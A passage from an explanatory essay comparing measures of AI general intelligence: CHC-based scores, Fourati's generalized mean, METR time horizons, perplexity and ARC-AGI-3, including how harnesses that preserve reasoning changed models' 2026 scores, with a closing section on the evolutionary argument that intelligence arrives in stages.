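| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give sample questions instead of setting a fixed exam. An evaluator asks the model questions like these and judges whether it has the ability. Where a public dataset exists, they usually treat a high score on it as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise rewording questions in case the developers trained on them. This makes the score harder to game, but it also makes it depend heavily on the evaluator's judgment, and they accept that different people may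 arrive at different totals.

GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage means that it had no appreciable ability to retain what it learned from one interaction to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. Developers often work around it by putting everything the model might need, even a whole codebase, into its context window, the text it can read at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this workaround inefficient and say it fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated material.

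The scores are now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still took its machine scores from their table. The 57% is a 2025 model's score, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the level of GPT-6 Astra or its rivals.

This battery includes milestone tasks, but they count for very little of the score. The maze belongs to spatial scanning, which is worth one point in a hundred, and the card-sorting task is worth another. GPT-5 got neither point. If it learned to solve any maze, its score would rise from 57% to 58%.

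### Is 57% more than halfway?

A percentage on a test depends on which questions the designer included and how many points each one carries. It has no fixed unit like the kilometer, so a score of 57% does not show that a system is more than halfway to human-level general intelligence.

Suppose a test has 100 problems and a model improves from 30 to 50. If the 20 new solutions all depend on one trick, the model may have learned only that trick, and if the test had included two such problems instead of 20, the gain would have been about two points. The newer model would probably still score higher on both versions of the test. Changing the questions can therefore change the size of the gap between models without changing their ranking.

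GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and seven came from reasoning. All points count equally toward the total, though someone interested in reasoning might consider those seven more important than the other 23.

The score also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. McGrew's list has one broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of their score. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

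The score is also capped at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so AI systems' later achievements in research mathematics cannot raise the score.

### A good average with a missing part

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can be misleading, since a system could score 90% and still store no lasting memories. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the scores because it lets strength in one domain, such as mathematics, make up for the complete absence of another, such as memory, even though a person needs memory to do mathematics.

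Fourati replaces the average with a family of averages known as the generalized mean:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, written as fractions, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and for extremely negative p the result is close to the lowest score. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) replaces it there.

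A system that scores 64% in nine domains and zero in a tenth has an ordinary average of 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576, or about 58%. The generalized mean with p = ½ averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. Nine roots of 0.8 and one of zero average 0.72, which gives about 52% when squared. The geometric mean should be zero because one score is zero, but Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth to keep the formulas from breaking down, which raises the result to 17%.

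| Value of p | Nine domains at 64%, one at zero | GPT-4, from Fourati | GPT-5, from Fourati |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 58% | 27% | 58% |
| ½ | 52% | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 17% | 0% | 16% |
| −½ | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Averaged over all p from −1 to 1 | 24% | 7% | 24% |

The bottom row shows Fourati's coherence-adjusted score, which is 24% for GPT-5. That is well under half of GPT-5's ordinary average, which Fourati gives as 58% and Hendrycks and colleagues give as 57%. The invented system's score drops by almost the same amount, so the single zero accounts for most of the drop.

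The steps on this scale are even less equal than before. If the invented system's missing ability went from zero to 1%, its ordinary average would rise by 0.1 points, but its coherence-adjusted score would jump from 24% to 38%. At 30% for that ability, the score would reach 59%. In a similar simulation, Fourati gave an imagined successor to GPT-5 a score of 30% for memory storage and presented the large gain as a sensible reward for improving the weakest ability. That is reasonable for a rise to 30%, but it is much harder to believe that the first 1% is worth 14 points. An evaluator's decision to give a little credit or none could produce the whole jump.

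Fourati also notes that GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, was between about 10% and 18%, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the two tests use different scales, so there is no reason to expect their percentages to agree even if both tests are good.

Both totals depend on a choice about how much a gap should matter, which mathematics can't settle. The amnesia may not matter to a company that wants a proofreader, but it would matter a great deal to one that wants an assistant to learn the business over several months. The ten separate scores are more useful to both companies than either total.

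### Ranking a model among people

The cognitive framework that Burnell, Kelly and colleagues published in March 2026 covers ten faculties and does not combine their scores into a total. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to record speed for every faculty, but they don't count it as a faculty itself, partly because it depends on hardware.

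Their protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, and the set should vary in format and in difficulty for people. The questions stay private, and an independent third party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
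3. For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

The profile should also show how uncertain each figure is. A model may give different answers when it repeats a task, and a poorly designed task may not isolate the faculty it is supposed to test.

The framework came without a full set of tests. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks have large gaps. Along with the framework, Burnell and Kelly announced a competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026, to build tests and try them on leading models, and the organizers scheduled the results for June 1. Even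 a winning test needs results from a representative human sample before anyone can convert a model's score on it into a percentile.

Percentiles have a clear meaning, unlike percentage scores on a test. A model at the 80th percentile outperforms 80% of the people in the sample, and anyone can repeat the comparison. But the same gain in percentile can require very different gains in ability. If scores follow a bell curve, going from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), while going from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1, more than four times as much. A system that already outperforms everyone in the sample cannot rise any further, however much it improves.

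### The same test in a different kind of mind

One point in the CHC-based score is for handling letters, with tasks such as finding the missing letter in "do_r". GPT-4 did not get that point, although it scored two out of three for reading comprehension and full marks for writing. A child who couldn't find the missing letter would probably have trouble reading, but the same failure doesn't imply that for GPT-4, because a language model receives text in chunks that are often whole words, not as individual letters.

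A right answer can also reflect different abilities in a model than in a person. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a test of spatial working memory in which players search boxes for hidden tokens. On one version, Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.26. On a longer version, they scored 0.96, 0.48 and 0.27. A person with a near-perfect score must have kept track of the boxes mentally, but a model that can reread the record of its earlier moves has less to remember.

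Tools make this harder still. Suppose a model stores no memories itself, but its harness, the software around it, lets it save notes to a file and read them the next day, so it can recall an address from the day before. By the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, this could be another workaround that hides a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and users get the whole system. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the harness, and that a memory test becomes a search test if the system can look up the answers. They propose giving the people in the comparison the same tools, such as a notebook, which makes the comparison fairer but no longer tests unaided memory.

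*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls it an open question whether test items adapted from human batteries measure the same property in machines, and points out that decades of checking the tests on people cannot settle it. The results still have some value. If a user asks for yesterday's address and the model doesn't have it, the model lacks something useful, whatever psychologists would call it. The weak point is the inference from one item to a broad ability. Psychologists can make that inference for people because they have seen which scores go together in people, and they would need similar evidence from machines to make it for machines.

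### How long the task takes a person

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, rather than using human test batteries. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on each task, checks for cheating and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

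ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. α is higher for more capable agents, and β determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the best fit for an agent is α = 3.5 and β = 0.5. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = 3.5 ÷ 0.5 = 7, and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At an 80% chance, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon is only about 19 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore be unreliable on half-hour tasks.

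The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the horizon is not a sharp limit. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

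The horizons have risen very fast. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

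The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the agent succeeded on most of the tasks and few were long enough to find its limit. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 12-hour figure is therefore close to the upper end of what those tasks could measure.

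METR responded with harder tasks in its next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models continued to improve exponentially at some skills but did less well on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

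### Is an hour a natural unit?

The time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which are easier to interpret than points on a test. The choice of scale can greatly affect how large an improvement looks. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the CHC-based score roughly doubled, Fourati's score more than tripled and the time horizon became about 34 times as long, so none of these ratios can be treated as the amount by which AI improved.

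The time a task takes humans may not be a consistent measure of how hard it is for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this straight-line assumption by refitting the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a curve that could bend. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than a straight line did, which is good evidence that the bend is real for these tasks.

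The human times are uncertain as well. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The time it takes for horizons to double, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change the doubling time, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single value. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

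*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 essay, argues against using human time as a common scale of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. The essay also argues that tasks with a clear, checkable solution are unusually easy to train AI on, so a benchmark made of them will tend to exaggerate what AI can do elsewhere. The November results on judgment fit that argument. The comparison with Shannon and Amundsen is less of a problem for METR's scale, because METR applies it mostly to software tasks, where human time tracks difficulty for AI fairly well.

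METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking part of it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that benchmark-based time horizons are longer than those for real work by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google, at an 80% success rate. Those figures compare the companies' own data with horizons that forecasters had inferred from an index pooling many benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from the inference. Even if Naam's figures are ten times too high, the remaining three- to fourfold gap would mislead a manager who planned a week's work from the published chart.

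### How well a model predicts text

Perplexity needs neither human test-takers nor a set of tasks. It measures how uncertain a language model is about text that it did not see during pretraining, the early stage in which it learns from text:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ q)

Here q is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave three successive words probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, the values of −log₂ q are 1, 2 and 3, their average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers more often report the average itself, which they call the loss. (Real models predict tokens, which can be parts of words.)

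Perplexity misses much of what makes a finished model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at finishing tasks, which can greatly improve its work without improving its prediction of ordinary text. If AI companies agreed not to let their models' perplexity fall below some limit, a company that had reached the limit could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning. If the limit applied to a known collection of text, a company could also easily game it by leaving similar text out of the training data, which would make its model look weaker than it was.

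Perplexity has an exact unit, since each one-bit fall in the loss halves it, whether from 8 to 4 or from 4 to 2. But this is a unit of prediction, and equal gains in prediction can differ greatly in importance. If a 1,000-word solution depends on one number, a model that goes from giving the right number a 10% chance to being certain of it saves 3.3 bits and has learned to solve the problem. A model that still gets the number wrong can save as many bits by raising its probability for each of the other words from 50% to 50.12%.

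Psychological tests may not measure the same ability in people and machines. Perplexity, by contrast, has no obvious human score to compare a model with, because predicting the next word of a program is not a job that people do. An engineer does not need a human score to tell whether this month's model predicts better than last month's. But if perplexity were used to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, the companies would first have to agree on where human ability lies on the scale.

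## Does learning an unfamiliar game measure general intelligence?

The ARC-AGI tests aim to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, using tasks that people can solve without training but the best AI systems cannot. Unlike perplexity, this approach starts from human performance. Chollet published the first test in 2019 with his argument that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

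### Two rounds of grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. According to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds per task. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

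Language models did badly on these puzzles for years, even as the models got larger. Scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reasoned at length before answering. ARC Prize says that no other benchmark at the time pinpointed this change.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but required longer chains of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task.

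ARC Prize came to suspect that AI developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the models no longer had to work out much that was new. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC tasks do. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, then train it on the solutions that pass an automatic check. Keeping the test puzzles secret therefore offers little protection if they resemble the public ones.

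### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on March 25, 2026, replaced the puzzles of earlier versions with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can use at most five keys, an undo key and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The player has to work these out by trying actions and looking at what changes. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

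Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. In a game called ls20, the player has three lives, and random moves win the first level about once in 355 attempts. (ARC Prize keeps the games' full names secret because they might give away the goal.) *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player who gets stuck can restart the level, but the restart counts as an action.

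The games contain no words, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They rely on knowledge that people have from early childhood, for example that objects can collide and that some things pursue goals. ARC Prize says that they test four abilities:

- Exploration: choosing actions that reveal how the game works
- Modeling: turning observations into a model that predicts what an action will do
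- Goal-setting: working out what would count as winning
- Planning and execution: finding a route to the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens

A score does not show which ability an agent lacks. An agent that understands the controls but pursues the wrong goal can score zero, and so can one that never works out the controls.

The scores may also depend on perception. A person sees a picture, while a model may receive 4,096 color codes. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance. ARC Prize disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when it used a harness from Duke University, even though the game was presented in the same format. But that harness let the model write code to extract information from past screens, so the code may have handled some of the perception.

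### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human results do not show that an ordinary person can complete every game.

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, once each and without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives figures for the 25 public games that add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, while only 2 of 12 completed another. The private games, which are used for the official scores, are harder.

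"100%" therefore means that some people completed each game. To score 100%, an AI system must complete every game about as efficiently as the typical person who got through each level. People who gave up on a level do not count toward its baseline. A system at 100% is well above the average person at these games, and a system somewhat below 100% may be too. The forum writer momom2, who criticized the benchmark's design, estimated from the published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

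### Counting moves

ARC Prize scores each completed level by the number of actions the agent took:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

The baseline is the median among the people who completed the level. An incomplete level scores zero, and ARC Prize limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. Here is an invented result for a game with six levels.

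| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.53 and the weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 5.53 ÷ 21, or about 26%. An agent that completed all six levels with twice as many actions as a human would score 25%, slightly less than this agent, which didn't finish the game.

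The score counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason between moves for any length of time and at any cost without being penalized. The score therefore measures how much an agent learns from each action.

momom2 complains that squaring the ratio punishes every shortfall so heavily that the test says little about systems well below human level. There is something to this, but it doesn't explain the scores at launch. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level scores at least 4%. A model that completed every level, however clumsily, would have scored at least 4% overall. The leading models scored below 1% because they were failing to complete levels at all.

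### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. ARC Prize tests companies' models on 55 unpublished "semi-private" games. It gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model to win and to reply with an action, and said that its whole reply would be carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize later studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which still scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize traced their failures to three recurring reasoning errors.

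GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in July. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) that the low score had puzzled it because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

OpenAI blamed the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

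OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness preserved the reasoning from one move to the next and compacted a long history, condensing older material where the official harness deleted it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. On a game called cd82, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol now completed all six. (Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had done the same.)

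The starting figure is 13.3% rather than 7.8%, apparently because OpenAI used the easier public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, list 13.33% as Sol's score on those games. Their harness, Schema, has a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With two Claude models, it scored 99% on the public games. This is not a first-attempt score, because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. ARC Prize ignores results on the public games because anyone can study those games. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

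GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, and ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two ways. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model keeps, it scored 62.7%. With a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, it scored 99.9%. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

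Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed an even wider gap in October. ARC Prize announced the year's final results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%.

| When (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
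| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize also held competitions for systems that run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but no one has yet claimed that track's $700,000 grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen's system won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, while the previous year's winner scored 24%.

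*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, using an openly available model and one graphics card. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any reusable scripts to files, which it can consult after earlier text has left its context window. Frieder did not train it on the test games.

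### The model, its memory or the set-up?

Astra scored 62.7% in one of ARC Prize's runs and 99.9% in the other. Its weights were the same in both, so the 37-point gap cannot come from what the model learned in training. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in less than two months.

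But the title of Constantin's article overstates the case. By ARC Prize's description, the adapter adds no hints about the games and only gives the model back its own earlier work. The Duke harness, by contrast, was designed by people who could see a few of the public games. It helped Opus 4.6 greatly on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize reasonably concluded that such a score partly measures the ingenuity of the harness's designers. Astra's adapter worked on nearly all of the games, though nobody at OpenAI had seen them.

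The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If ARC Prize had wiped their memories after every key press and left them a note, their scores would presumably have fallen too, but that would not have shown that they had become less intelligent.

The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, since it treats them all alike. It also tests how well a model decides what to write down, which matters in any job too long to fit into a context window. Claude Fable 5.2 may lead on this harness because it plays better, takes better notes, or both.

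It is less clear which part of the adapter raised Astra's score. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range. This fits OpenAI's account, since a model that has to work out the game again every turn should benefit more from extra thinking. But Constantin notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of the game may have mattered more. A run that kept the full record but discarded the reasoning would help settle this.

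ARC Prize has changed its position on harnesses. In March it said that official scores would not use one, arguing that a future AGI would not need such help. momom2 compared this to banning step-by-step reasoning on ARC-AGI-1, and predicted that the games would become easy once models learned to organize their own work. ARC Prize did expect companies to build the best general ideas from harnesses into their products, as they had with step-by-step reasoning, and preserved reasoning seems to be an example. Since September it has published both scores, which is more informative than publishing either alone.

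### Learning in general, or one family of puzzles?

There is a good case that these scores show real progress in learning new tasks. The games were new to the models, and ARC Prize deliberately made the private ones unlike the public ones. An agent gets no instructions and loses points for wasted moves. Harness improvements can't account for the whole rise, because the best score without the adapter went from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. An agent that had merely memorized similar games would have less need to do that.

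Learning these games may measure something narrower than general intelligence, because the games have so much in common. A single studio made them all, with the same grid and the same few controls, and every one ends in an unambiguous win. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize warns against this, and its experience with the earlier puzzles makes the concern hard to dismiss, although it has presented no evidence that OpenAI did this with the games.

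Some narrow systems have also scored fairly well. The winner of a 2025 trial competition, which scored 12.58% on three hidden games, was a small image-processing network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That beats the previous year's winning score, but the model is clearly not a general intelligence. In the terms of the first section, middling scores have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A score near 100% from a model that also writes software and proves theorems is much better evidence of general intelligence.

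So far, the scores have not predicted other abilities very well. By March 2026, ARC Prize took progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that leading models were excellent at reasoning, but those models then scored below 1% on the games. Nor did a low score on the games mean that a model could do little of value. When Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, its time horizon on software tasks was already about 12 hours, and Sol, which scored 7.8%, settled a famous conjecture.

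The results therefore don't prove either camp right. They are strong evidence that the best models can learn an unfamiliar, rule-governed game in fewer moves than most people, provided the models have a memory of what they were doing. But they are weak evidence about skills that take months to acquire, depend on other people or a body, or have no clear sign of success. Small grid games cover only a few of the human skills in ARC Prize's definition of AGI. A more informative test would give the same models unfamiliar tasks from other designers, in formats that developers had no reason to train for.

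### After the games

In March, Chollet and his colleagues wrote that an AI system would beat ARC-AGI-3 when it matched human action efficiency on the private games at first sight. GPT-6.2 Astra, with the adapter, has now done so on the semi-private games. ARC Prize said in September that it was not claiming AGI, and it is building another test.

ARC Prize had said in its March report that the gap between AI and people would keep changing and that new versions of the test would be needed, though critics may still call this moving the goalposts. Under this policy, failing the test is stronger evidence against general intelligence than passing is for it. If a system fails tasks that people can easily learn, it lacks some part of general intelligence as ARC Prize defines it, at least in that set-up. If it passes, designers look for other tasks that it might fail. The series could support a claim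 that AGI had arrived only if they searched hard and repeatedly found none.

The same report said that AI reasoning works only in fields where the model has enough knowledge and gets exact feedback. Astra's results cast doubt on the first condition, since the games were designed to require almost no specialist knowledge and to be unlike anything in the training data. The results don't test whether exact feedback is necessary, because finishing a level provides it.

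Faisal reports that ARC Prize said in December that AI had shown it could exhaustively work through open mathematical problems once someone had formalized them. ARC Prize cited OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and said that these drew on the same toolkit as the games: goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration. This may be so, but Sol's conjecture and its 7.8% score show that a model can have enough of the toolkit for mathematics and still do badly at the games under the standard harness.

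ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, targets what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Scoring these tasks will be harder than scoring games. A game has a winning position, and ordinary people who completed one typically took about eight minutes, so ARC Prize could use their move counts as a baseline. Most people rarely have an original idea, and can't be expected to have one on demand in a 90-minute session.

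## Should we expect general intelligence to arrive by steps?

Animals could find their way around and remember things long before humans could do algebra. If machine intelligence has to develop in roughly the same order, an agent that navigates as well as an animal is partway to human-level intelligence, and a maze is a sensible place to start. The main argument for this view is based on how long evolution spent on each stage.

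### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the argument its classic form in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Mammals arrived 250 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. About 85% of the time since life began had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. Brooks inferred that language, expert knowledge and reasoning must be fairly simple for a creature that can already move around and sense its surroundings.

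Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had made a similar case in *Mind Children* (1988). He described deliberate reasoning as a thin veneer, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, over a billion years of skill at sensing and moving. In his view, reasoning works only because this older skill supports it.

The idea still has prominent defenders. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that researchers needed some hint of how to design a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control machines much smarter than people.

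Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Evolution took far longer to produce mobile, sensing animals than to get from them to humans.
2. The longer evolution took over an ability, the harder that ability is to produce.
3. What was hard for evolution is also hard for engineers.
4. The later abilities depend on the earlier ones.
5. Therefore, engineers must reach animal-level intelligence first, and by then they will have done most of the work.

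The rough dates are not in dispute, but everything between them and the conclusion is open to doubt.

### What a long wait shows

Evolution has no goal of producing intelligence, and much of the time before the first animals went to other developments. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that cells had to evolve a chemistry for handling energy, which engineers can skip because computers run on electricity. Oxygen-breathing life also had to wait hundreds of millions of years for microbes to put enough oxygen into the atmosphere. These delays are not evidence that navigation is hard to build.

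An ability can also evolve late because it gave no net advantage earlier. Larger brains use more energy and can take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Better learning may therefore evolve late more because the environment is dangerous than because the design is difficult.

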